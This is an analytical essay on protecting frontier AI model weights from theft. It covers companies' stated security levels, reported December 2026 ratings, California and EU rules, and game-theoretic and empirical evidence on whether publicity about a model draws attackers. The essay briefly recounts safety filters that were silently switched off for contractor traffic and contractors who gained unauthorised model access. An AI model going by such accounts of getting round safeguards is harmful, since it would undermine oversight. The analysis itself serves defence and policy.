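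Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a much stricter standard than ASL-3, under which weight theft should not significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have a high level of access. The company is funding "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and said in April 2026 that it had launched the planned projects. Mowshowitz calls the progress Anthropic reported in August marginal.

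### What other developers promise

Other developers have mostly described the level of protection they aim for, with less detail about how they reach it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework all address weight theft. The table lists the aims in the 2025 versions of these four documents, alongside Anthropic's latest aims.

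| Company | Date | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Several layers of security for models it rates "High"; no further development of "Critical" models until it has specified controls for them |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or hacking, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
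| Meta | February 2025 | Access for a small group only, with protection against theft; for the riskiest models, as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Prevent theft of critical model information by a "motivated non-state actor" |

These aims are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to check, because RAND has published lists of what each level involves. Anthropic and xAI say which attackers they intend to stop, and both aim to stop those up to roughly the same level of capability, below that of states. Meta's wording allows it to decide that a measure costs too much. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical, so the controls it now applies to that model matter more than its 2025 promise.

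The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted discussion of sensitive projects to approved staff, kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and blocked internet connections by default. Blocking connections by default goes further than an egress limit, because it restricts where data can go as well as how fast. All three measures are in line with RAND's recommendations, but how much of the company they cover is not public.

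### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

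Many other reports repeated the rating, including ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) in Israel and Georgakopoulos's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) in Greece. They all depend on the same two people, so they add no evidence. In some, the rating is also harsher. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies "below" SL3 in its summary but "at or below" it in the text.

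Two former US officials criticised the companies by name. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also said the companies' spending on security did not match how they talk about risk.

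Anthropic disputed how the story described the assessments. It said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

The objection is reasonable, but it matters less than it might seem, because one missing measure is enough to show that a company falls short of a level. RAND's levels are cumulative, so confirming that a company has reached SL3 would require checking every measure, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic's published exclusion of sophisticated insiders suggests that it isn't fully at SL3, and its exclusion of states puts it below SL4. Its rating is therefore consistent with its own statements. OpenAI has made no comparable public statement, so its rating depends much more on the assessors' judgement.

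The rating is also too coarse to show which company is more secure, or how far "just below" SL3 is. It doesn't measure the chance of a theft either, since nobody has tested whether a company at SL3 keeps out the attackers that level is supposed to stop. The rating fits Thiergart's guess in May 2025 that most frontier companies were moving from SL2 to SL3. If both were right, the two companies advanced by at most about one level in a year and a half.

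A company's report on its own security is most convincing where the company admits a weakness, because it has little reason to invent one. A list of controls is weaker evidence because it shows only that each control exists somewhere. Even the company may not know whether a control works as intended or covers every copy of the weights.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons blocked nothing in about 133 million exchanges from its human feedback contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing alerted the staff. These filters do not protect weights, but an egress limit or an access log could fail unnoticed in the same way.

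In another incident in April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it found out through an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A fast response helps only once somebody notices the intrusion, and a company's list of controls can't show how long that would take.

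A review by people with inside access could establish much more, especially if they were allowed to attack the systems that hold the weights. On the day the *Financial Times* published its story, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to get access to AI developers' internal systems, though he was talking about models' capabilities and safety measures in general. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer who reads a report checks the company's reasoning but doesn't test its security by trying to break in.

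### Why companies stop short

Better security slows the work AI companies care about most. According to Mehta, Rosen said the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could delay new models. A researcher who has to wait for a colleague's approval runs fewer experiments in a week. Money is a smaller obstacle for companies this rich, but Jeffrey Ladish roughly guesses that SL5 would take a third of the budget, which would be hard for any of them to justify to investors.

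When competitors overtake a more careful company, their models may still be easy to steal. A thief who can't get the best-protected model can then take one that is nearly as good. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that one developer's security benefits society much less if the others don't match it.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It said that one company alone might be unable to reach the higher levels of its old policy, and cited RAND's 2024 conclusion that nobody could yet keep out the most capable states (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate chapter from the company's own plans.

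This is a good reason for not having reached SL5 but a poor one for falling short of SL3, because the SL3 measures are mostly known methods that a rich company could buy or build without a government's help. SL4 lies in between. Rosen and Neuberger want governments involved for different reasons, and both could be right. Rosen thinks companies need classified information about threats and specialised expertise, which only a government can provide. Neuberger wants the companies to face requirements. A legal duty would also reduce the competitive problem, at least among companies under the same law, because none could gain time by skipping the work.

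On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

The delay mainly helps weight security by giving Anthropic time to strengthen its protections before it has more valuable weights to protect. Six weeks could be long enough to extend monitoring, remove unnecessary access or fix known gaps, but building an isolated data centre or obtaining chips with better protection takes years. The delay also doesn't reduce the number of copies of Anthropic's existing models.

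The sacrifice may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept the much longer ones that SL4 or SL5 might require.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the company's cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that said it protected its weights only against amateurs could comply, as long as it followed the practices it described.

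The law makes these self-reports somewhat more reliable because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies may still leave out details to protect trade secrets or their own security.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to state which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include outsiders not backed by a state as well as insiders.

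The code also says signatories should keep track of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, limit access to the people and software that need it, and check the backgrounds of staff who could obtain the weights. They should have outsiders review their security and try to break in. If someone steals the weights, the company should normally tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been hurt. This is stricter than California's rule.

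The security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. At the current pace of open-weight releases, a closed model becomes exempt within months.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. The code requires companies to set a security goal that covers insiders, but it doesn't specify how skilled or well placed an insider they must be able to stop. Anthropic excludes everyone who can request access to the weights. It is up to the AI Office, which gained the power to fine companies in August 2026, to judge whether that satisfies the requirement.

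## The argument that publicity draws attackers

If publicity about a model draws attackers, it does so because it raises how much they think the weights are worth, whereas a company's defences lower their chance of success. People who write about weight theft often assume that powerful models attract thieves, but they rarely ask how thieves learn which models are powerful, or whether a company that said less would face fewer of them.

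### Who has made the claim

It is unclear who first made this claim, but the general idea is older than today's models. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to an idea increases risk, even if people could already have known about it. Al-Qaeda provides an unusually explicit real example. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later found on a computer from Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

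The closest early version of this argument for AI is in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 forum post by Ladish, then at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance. They wrote that "it is the perception of state actors which matters". A state may want a model because it wrongly thinks the model has strategic value, or overlook one that does. They didn't discuss companies' announcements, and they recommended better security rather than less publicity.

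Others have said that weights will attract thieves, but not that publicity is the reason. Nova DasSarma, then responsible for computer security at Anthropic, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2022 that weights were "a very appealing target" because such a small file could cost millions of dollars to produce. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that adversaries would try to steal it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos #2*). His reason was how much the theft of such a capable model would matter, which would apply equally to a secret model that adversaries knew about. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus also describes weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored theft.

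The claim that publicity itself adds attackers is therefore mostly an inference from remarks like these, and it needs an argument of its own.

### The attacker's calculation

Economists often treat crime as a choice that people make by comparing gains with costs. On this view, an attacker should attack when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker believes the weights are worth, and C is the cost, including any expected punishment. The lowest value at which an attack pays is therefore C ÷ p.

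Publicity about a model's capabilities can raise V. News of where the model runs or who has access to it can raise p or lower C, because the attacker has less to find out. Disclosures about its security could raise or lower the attacker's estimate of p.

Suppose a criminal group and a state are considering the same model. The numbers are invented:

| Attacker | Chance of success | Cost | Believed value | Expected gain before costs | Decision |
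|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, before publicity | 5% | $200,000 | $2 million | $100,000 | Stays away |
| Group, after publicity | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million | $500,000 | Attacks |
| Group, after publicity and better security | 1% | $200,000 | $10 million | $100,000 | Stays away |
| State, before publicity | 20% | $20 million | $1 billion | $200 million | Attacks |

At a 5% chance of success, the group attacks only if it values the model at more than $4 million, and publicity changes its decision by raising its valuation above that amount. The state's threshold is $100 million, but it valued the model at more than that before any publicity. Publicity therefore matters most for attackers who find the attack barely worth the cost, and better security can cancel its effect on them. Deterring the state through better security would mean cutting its chance of success below 2%, which is probably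 beyond any AI company today.

Weaker attackers add to the danger from states, although Banerjee isn't worried about them because states would be more dangerous. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing the weights and publicity brings in five groups with a 5% chance each, the probability of theft rises to about 38%, if the attempts are independent. A criminal group might also do things with the weights that a state would avoid, such as publishing them.

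Publicity could affect how hard a state tries to steal a model it would attack anyway. Suppose the state can choose between an ordinary operation, which costs $20 million and has a 20% chance of success, and a top-priority operation, which costs $500 million and has a 60% chance. If it values the model at $1 billion, the ordinary operation has the higher expected profit, at $180 million against $100 million. If it values the model at $2 billion, the top-priority operation does, at $700 million against $380 million. The top-priority operation becomes the better choice once the model is worth more than $1.2 billion to the state. Publicity that raised the state's estimate past that point would triple its chance of success without adding any attackers, so a count of attempted thefts would not show the effect.

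The gain also depends on what the attacker can get without stealing. If the group could download an open-weight model that it values at $8 million, it would gain only $2 million by stealing the $10 million one, and it would stay away again. Publicity should therefore have the most effect when a company announces a model that it won't release, because everyone then learns that customers can't buy the model and that no open-weight model matches it.

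Attackers may not believe the publicity, since AI companies have a reason to exaggerate. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts "cheap talk", where lying carries no penalty, with verifiable disclosure, where the penalty is infinite. An advertisement is close to cheap talk. Test results from a government institute, or security flaws that other companies confirm and fix, are much harder to fake and should raise V more.

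The formula fits attackers who want to impress their friends less well than those who want to use the model. Ladish and Heim note that teenagers were probably behind the 2020 hijacking of celebrities' Twitter accounts, and perhaps the 2022 theft of data from the chipmaker Nvidia. Attackers like these may want a famous victim for its own sake, so the company's fame could matter more to them than what its model can do.

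### Visibility in criminology

Criminologists treat visibility as separate from value. In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian. Their approach became known as routine activity theory because people's daily routines affect how often this happens. It helped to explain why crime in the United States rose in the 1960s while incomes and education were improving. More homes stood empty during the day, and valuable goods had become easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

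According to Cohen and Felson, a target's suitability for theft depends on its value, its visibility, the offender's access to it and its inertia, meaning how hard it is to remove. Model weights are harder to remove than most computer files because they are large. Compression makes them easier to steal, much as televisions became easier to steal when they got lighter.

Publicity could add attackers in two ways. It could lead someone already considering stealing a model to think it more valuable, or bring the model to the attention of someone who had never thought of stealing one. A criminal group with thousands of companies to choose from might need an announcement to think of theft, whereas a state that follows AI closely wouldn't.

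Publicity may also lead to better protection. A company that says its model is important to national security has a stronger case for help from intelligence agencies, and its staff may take security more seriously.

Cohen and Felson had burglary and violence in mind, and their theory may not fit hacking as well. Majid Yar argued in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005) that people all over the world can see whatever is online, so targets there differ little in visibility. His argument holds for public websites, but outsiders may not know that an unreleased model on a private network exists.

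### Whether to show the defences

Once a company has announced a model, it can still choose how much attackers know about its defences. Game theorists have studied a similar choice for governments that protect cities and other sites against terrorists.

In *Choosing What to Protect* (2007), Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson modelled a defender who divides resources among several sites and an attacker who then picks one. The defender did better when the attacker could see how the resources were divided, because protection diverts attackers only if they know about it. But protecting one site made attacks on the others more likely. A government responsible for every site can allow for this, but competing AI companies have little reason to. DasSarma described the aim of ordinary security as having enough obstacles that attackers might "go and attack somebody else". Society gains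 little if they then attack another company whose model is almost as good.

Visible defences can also lead attackers to try harder. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007), Jun Zhuang and Bier modelled an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. They found that stronger defences could reduce that effort, by making an attack less worthwhile, or increase it, as the attacker tries to make up for a lower chance of success. A criminal group with other targets will probably move on, while a state that wants one particular model may try harder.

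*A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) summarises a game by the political scientist Robert Powell in which the defender knows which of its sites are weak and the attacker doesn't. Extra guards at the weak sites would show the attacker where to strike, so the defender hides the weakness by protecting all its sites alike. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (2011), Zhuang and Bier also found that hiding or misrepresenting defences could benefit the defender if the attacker was unsure what kind of defender it faced.

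Announcing extra protection for a model can reveal how capable and valuable it is, as well as weaknesses in its security, even if the company says nothing about test scores. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the step a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model needed that much protection but could no longer rule it out. Even so, attackers could learn from the announcement which of Anthropic's models might be the most dangerous.

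A company can sometimes reveal that it has a defence while hiding the part that matters. *Deception by Design* (2015) describes a network with real systems and honeypots, which are fake systems that exist to catch intruders. The attacker sees only how the defender presents each system, and then attacks or withdraws. Suppose that breaking into a real system gains the attacker v, that any attack costs c, and that attacking a honeypot costs an extra h. If a fraction r of the systems that look real are real, the attacker should attack only when

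r × v > c + (1 − r) × h

The same reasoning applies to fake weights. The criminal group expected to gain $500,000 from attacking the $10 million model. If half of the files that look like weights are decoys, the expected gain falls to $250,000. If opening a decoy also exposes the group's tools, at a cost of $150,000, the expected cost of the attack rises from $200,000 to $275,000, and the group stays away. This works only if the group knows that there are decoys but not which files they are.

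Announcing strong security deters only attackers who believe the announcement. Any company can say that its security is excellent, so attackers learn little from the claim alone. They would learn more from proof, even about companies that stayed silent. Suppose every company is at SL1, SL2 or SL3 and could prove its level for free. Those at SL3 would do so, and attackers would conclude that silent companies were at SL1 or SL2. Companies at SL2 would then have a reason to prove their level too, leaving only those at SL1 silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this kind of reasoning around 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods.

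It works less well for weight security, because proof is expensive and its details could help an attacker. Outside reviews and fines for false statements may be the best substitutes, since they make lying riskier without requiring the company to publish everything.

These are mathematical results about imagined attackers, and most come from research on terrorism. They show that hiding and revealing can both be sensible, but a company can't use them to work out which attackers it faces.

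### Silence as a signal

If announcements draw attackers, a company could say nothing, but silence can also give information away. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick et al., 2017) describes signalling games, in which one player has private information and the other has to infer it from what the first player does. Saying nothing is one such action, so an attacker can draw inferences from a company's silence.

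In 1940, American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission so as not to help Germany. Two years later Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to the discovery of spontaneous fission, which he had helped to make in 1940. He found that papers on fission had stopped. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

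Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists had published so much before they went quiet. A company that announced a new model every few months and then suddenly stopped would give a similar signal. A company that had always kept quiet would reveal much less, but hardly any AI company has done that.

People can also notice what a secret model does. Mowshowitz reports that on 2 April 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, a commentator known as Tenobrus worked out that the company had a system searching open-source software for security flaws and had not disclosed that it had a more capable model.

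A well-resourced state may not need such clues. Soviet spies in London had obtained a British report on building a bomb by the autumn of 1941, months before Flyorov's letter. A state today could learn about a model from an employee, a supplier or an organisation that tests it early. Ladish and Heim add that militaries and intelligence agencies can read the same public arguments about the importance of AI as everyone else.

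But a government may not act on intelligence right away. The Soviet government did not order work on uranium to resume until September 1942, about a year after the spies' report, and it is uncertain how much Flyorov's letter contributed. An intelligence agency could likewise know about a model for months before its government made stealing it a priority. Publicity may shorten that delay by bringing the model to senior politicians' attention. This effect is probably weaker than it was in 2022, because governments no longer need persuading that AI matters, but they can still learn from an announcement which company is ahead, and by how much.

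### Secrecy about how the defences work

Many security experts are suspicious of secrecy. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces their reasons to the 19th century. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea as "The enemy knows the system being used."

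Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can help a little. If a company builds the best defences it can and then keeps quiet about them, an attacker has more to find out. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because an attacker can still find a hidden flaw, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who might have found it first and reported it.

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the design of the defences, so it doesn't show that publicity about a model's capabilities is harmless. If a system stayed perfectly secure even when attackers knew its design, p would be zero and it wouldn't matter how much they wanted the model. But nobody knows how to build a perfectly secure system, as Hall and colleagues point out, and as long as p is above zero, a higher V can attract more attackers.

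The principle does support planning as if attackers already know where the model runs and how the company protects it. The weights, like the key, have to stay secret. A company can still hide details that are easy to change, such as the exact egress limit or the location of decoys, as long as the weights would stay secure if attackers discovered those details.

The benefits of openness also depend on who can check the system. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open-source software is safer only if people actually study the code and developers fix the flaws promptly. Outsiders can download an encryption program and try to break it, but they can't legally test an AI company's private network without its permission. Publishing a detailed description of that network would therefore help attackers more than reviewers. Giving the details to a few vetted testers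 would bring most of the scrutiny at less risk. The company could then publish their findings after fixing the flaws, as is common in software security.

### What secrecy costs

A company can hardly hide the abilities of a model it sells, because customers and investors need to know what the model can do. Secrecy about an unreleased model does less harm to the company but may do more harm to other people.

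In its Mythos announcement, Anthropic warned defenders that attackers might soon have similar tools. It said it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and less than 1% of what it had found had been fixed. It advised organisations to search their own code with models already on sale and to install fixes faster. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the risk.

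Anthropic could have warned only the organisations that received the model, a group of launch partners and more than 40 others. But a private warning would have missed most of the people who needed it, and a group that large would have struggled to keep it secret. However, the security analyst JD Work warned that publicity might prompt attackers who had been saving zero-days to hurry to use them before anyone fixed the flaws.

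Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny of the model itself. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called it risky to keep models for internal use and urged Anthropic to release Mythos, even in a version that refused too many hacking requests, arguing that a company learns much more about a model by releasing it. Mowshowitz disagreed because he thought defenders needed time to secure the most important software first. Announcing a model without releasing it is a compromise between these positions, but it gives outsiders little chance to check the company's claims.

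The public also needs to know about dangerous abilities to decide what to do about them. According to Ball, people in authority had recently said that models with obvious implications for national security were not coming. If Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, they might still believe it. Ball expects companies to withhold more of their best models, which would leave the public knowing less about what is happening.

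Delaying the announcement of a model by a few weeks is probably better than never announcing it. The company could tighten its security before attackers heard about the model, and defenders would get their warning only a little later. This works only if the company uses the time and the model doesn't leak in the meantime.

### What the law allows companies to withhold

Companies can't legally keep everything secret. Provos notes in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that New York and California both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any serious incident. California's law also requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, so some publicity about capabilities is compulsory.

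The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could therefore leave out its egress limit or the location of its weights, but would find it harder to justify hiding that a released model could help someone make a weapon.

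Developers can keep much more from the public about models that they use only internally. In California, they must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, but the public has no right to see these under public-records law. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice give full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where these are needed to deal with the risks. The published summaries leave out details that would weaken the companies' security or expose commercial secrets.

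These arrangements let a government learn about a dangerous model without an announcement that could attract thieves, but they don't warn hospitals or banks. They also don't exempt companies that sell shares to the public from having to tell investors about their main risks. Anthropic's prospectus, which any would-be thief can read, therefore had to discuss threats to the company's business.

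## Evidence from other industries on visibility and attacks

There are too few known thefts of model weights to test whether publicity causes them, but other industries have recorded thousands of break-ins. In most studies, better-known companies suffer more attacks. But they are also larger, richer and more closely watched, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from being well known.

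### Which companies hackers break into

*What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) examined 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 on 224 companies listed on US stock exchanges. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published a later version in 2021 as *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*. The cases came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects reports of data breaches. Kamiya and colleagues kept only cases where an outsider used hacking or malware to get personal information, and counted an attack on a subsidiary as an attack on its parent.

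In one study, three measures of a company's visibility were associated with a higher risk of attack: its size, its membership of the Fortune 500 (a list of the largest US companies by revenue) and the share of it owned by large institutional investors. The link with institutional ownership was weak. Companies with high stock-market valuations and more intangible assets also suffered more attacks.

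In an average year, 0.47% of the companies were successfully attacked. The averages that Kamiya and colleagues report imply a rate of about 2.2% for Fortune 500 companies and 0.25% for the rest, nearly a ninefold difference. The difference is much smaller in their main analysis, which controls for size, age, profitability, growth, debt, investment, industry, year and other factors. With those controls, being in the Fortune 500 would raise a company's risk from the average of 0.47% to about 1.2%.

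Even this may not be an effect of fame. Kamiya and colleagues measured size by total assets, but the Fortune 500 ranks companies by revenue, so part of the remaining effect could reflect differences in revenue. Comparing companies just inside the list with companies just outside it would be more informative, because their revenues are almost the same. Care seems to matter at least as much as visibility. Companies whose boards had a risk committee suffered fewer attacks, and this link was stronger than the link between attacks and Fortune 500 membership.

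Chang, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Anatomy of Cyberattacks*, matched hacks from 2005 to 2019 in the same database with a directory of US businesses. Listed companies were 9.3 times as likely to be hacked as private firms, non-profits and government bodies, after controlling for sales, number of employees, industry, state and year. When the researchers compared individual sites, such as offices and shops, the ratio fell to 2.7, presumably because a listed company has many more sites to attack. The average organisation in their data has about seven employees, so a typical listed company differs from it in many ways besides being better known.

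### Fame, size and detection

A national supermarket chain is better known than a family-owned shop, but it also holds millions of customers' card details and employs thousands of people whom a hacker could trick. Its security team looks for intruders, and journalists will report a break-in. If someone hacks the shop, the owner may never find out.

Differences in detection could produce the whole pattern. Suppose hackers break into ten out of 100 famous companies and ten out of 100 obscure ones. If the famous companies discover and report eight of their break-ins and the obscure ones only two, it will look from the records as if fame makes a break-in four times as likely.

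In 2023, CIO Dive reported that researchers at AEI, a think tank, had found that companies were more likely to report a cyberattack if investors, analysts and the media followed them closely. Publicity could therefore increase the number of reported attacks even if the real number stayed the same. The researchers also found that profitable companies with good growth prospects and a lot of cash were more likely to be attacked later. Hackers may have chosen these companies for assets that would have been worth stealing without any publicity.

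Fame could also have an effect that the records don't show. Kamiya and colleagues had no data on failed attacks. If fame doubled the number of attempts on a company but its larger security budget halved their chance of success, the number of break-ins would stay the same. Chang and colleagues note that large companies have the means to conceal an attack, while small ones may not notice it or bother to report it. They conclude that the records could be biased in either direction.

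Kamiya and colleagues reduced the reporting problem by counting only thefts of personal information, which state laws require companies to disclose to the people affected. They also searched the news for 2012 and found 18 attacks, 17 of which were in the database. Their search would have missed attacks that no newspaper covered, but the disclosure laws make this sample better than most. Those laws don't apply when a company loses only its own secrets, so the attacks with the best records are among the least similar to weight theft.

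### Companies that mention their trade secrets

Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, tested whether companies that say in their annual reports that they have trade secrets suffer more data thefts afterwards. This kind of disclosure resembles advertising a powerful model, because it reveals that the company has something valuable but usually gives no details.

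The American Accounting Association says the study covered about 7,500 companies over nine years, and that about a third of the reports mentioned trade secrets. Companies that mentioned them were about 30% more likely, on average, to be breached. An increase of that size would take a 1% risk to 1.3%, a much smaller change than those linked to company size or a stock-market listing.

Companies that mention trade secrets presumably have more of them, and hackers could learn about those secrets in other ways. Ettredge and colleagues call their work a first step towards finding out whether disclosure itself attracts thieves. The link was strongest for younger companies, those with fewer employees and those in more competitive industries. This fits the idea that attackers learn from disclosures, because they learn more from an obscure company's filing than from one by a company they already know.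 But young, small companies may also have weaker security. A change in disclosure rules that made companies mention secrets they had held for years could help to separate these explanations.

In Diepenbrock (2018), *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, Ettredge says that disclosure pleases investors but helps competitors and attackers, and that managers should weigh the benefit against the risks.

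### Companies that advertise their good works

Charitable donations can affect a company's reputation without giving hackers more to steal, so they offer a way to study the effect of reputation separately from the value of what could be stolen. In *Too Good to Be True*, D'Arcy, Adjerid and colleagues (2020) compared outside ratings of companies' social performance with their data breaches, controlling for other company characteristics. The data covered breaches at 189 firms from 2005 to 2010, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Firms perceived to fake social responsibility become targets for hackers, study shows*.

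Companies known for good works outside their main business, such as philanthropy or recycling, were more likely to suffer a breach. A poor social record alone made no difference, but companies with both a poor record and such good works were at increased risk. UDaily's *Hackers target fake corporate social responsibility* reports that companies had fewer breaches if social responsibility was part of their core business, such as making environmentally friendly products.

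D'Arcy and colleagues think that some hackers, including disgruntled employees and activists, punish companies for hypocrisy. This is an inference, because the data contain breaches and ratings but not the hackers' reasons. If they are right, a company's public image can attract attackers who don't care how much its assets are worth. An AI company that stresses safety while racing to build stronger models might therefore provoke activists, however capable its models are.

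### Decoys that search engines could find

Researchers can make honeypots, or decoy machines, easier to find without making them more valuable. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) put decoys at 33 internet addresses on Stanford University's network. They controlled whether Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, could list the decoys. Hackers use these search engines to find targets.

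Eight addresses stayed hidden from both engines. Another 18 each let one engine find one service, either a web server or a remote login (SSH or Telnet). The last seven had appeared on the engines before, but Izhikevich and colleagues blocked both engines from them during the experiment. The table shows each group's malicious traffic per hour as a multiple of what the hidden decoys received. Malicious traffic here means attempts to log in, bypass the login or change something on the machine.

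| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH login | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet login | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Attackers also tried about three times as many different SSH passwords on the listed decoys. The web servers listed in the past drew the most malicious traffic, which suggests that attackers keep old lists and that hiding a machine again doesn't quickly undo the exposure. However, for at least two years those seven addresses had hosted a page about the university's own scans of the internet, so they may have attracted attention for reasons other than the listing.

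The exact ratios are uncertain, because only three addresses represented each combination of engine and service. Elsewhere in the study, one of four identical decoys in Singapore got visits from about a thousand times as many addresses on a Mexican company's network as the others did. But all nine ratios are above one, and this is the best evidence here that visibility alone can increase attacks.

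This evidence is about one particular kind of visibility, though. Attackers can learn from a Shodan listing where a machine is and what it runs, which is like learning where a company keeps its model. They can't learn from it that the machine holds anything special. Much of this traffic also comes from automated programs that try huge numbers of machines, and a well-run AI company should be able to stop most of them.

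### Publishing a software flaw

Publishing a flaw also helps attackers by showing them how to break in. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. Their records came from 14 honeypots and covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, some of the flaws were secret, some were public without a fix, and the rest were public with one.

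Arora and colleagues compared how attacks on published and secret flaws changed, and estimated that publication added an average of 0.74 attacks per machine per day. This estimate seems to rest on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but their table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average to about 0.25. Their regression, which allows for lasting differences between flaws, gives 0.11. Only 44 of the flaws were attacked, so a few of them could determine the result.

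Publication therefore probably increases attacks, but by less than the first estimate suggests. Fixes can also help attackers. When a flaw and its fix became public together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when a flaw became public without a fix. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers study the fix to learn how the flaw works.

### How far the results apply to model weights

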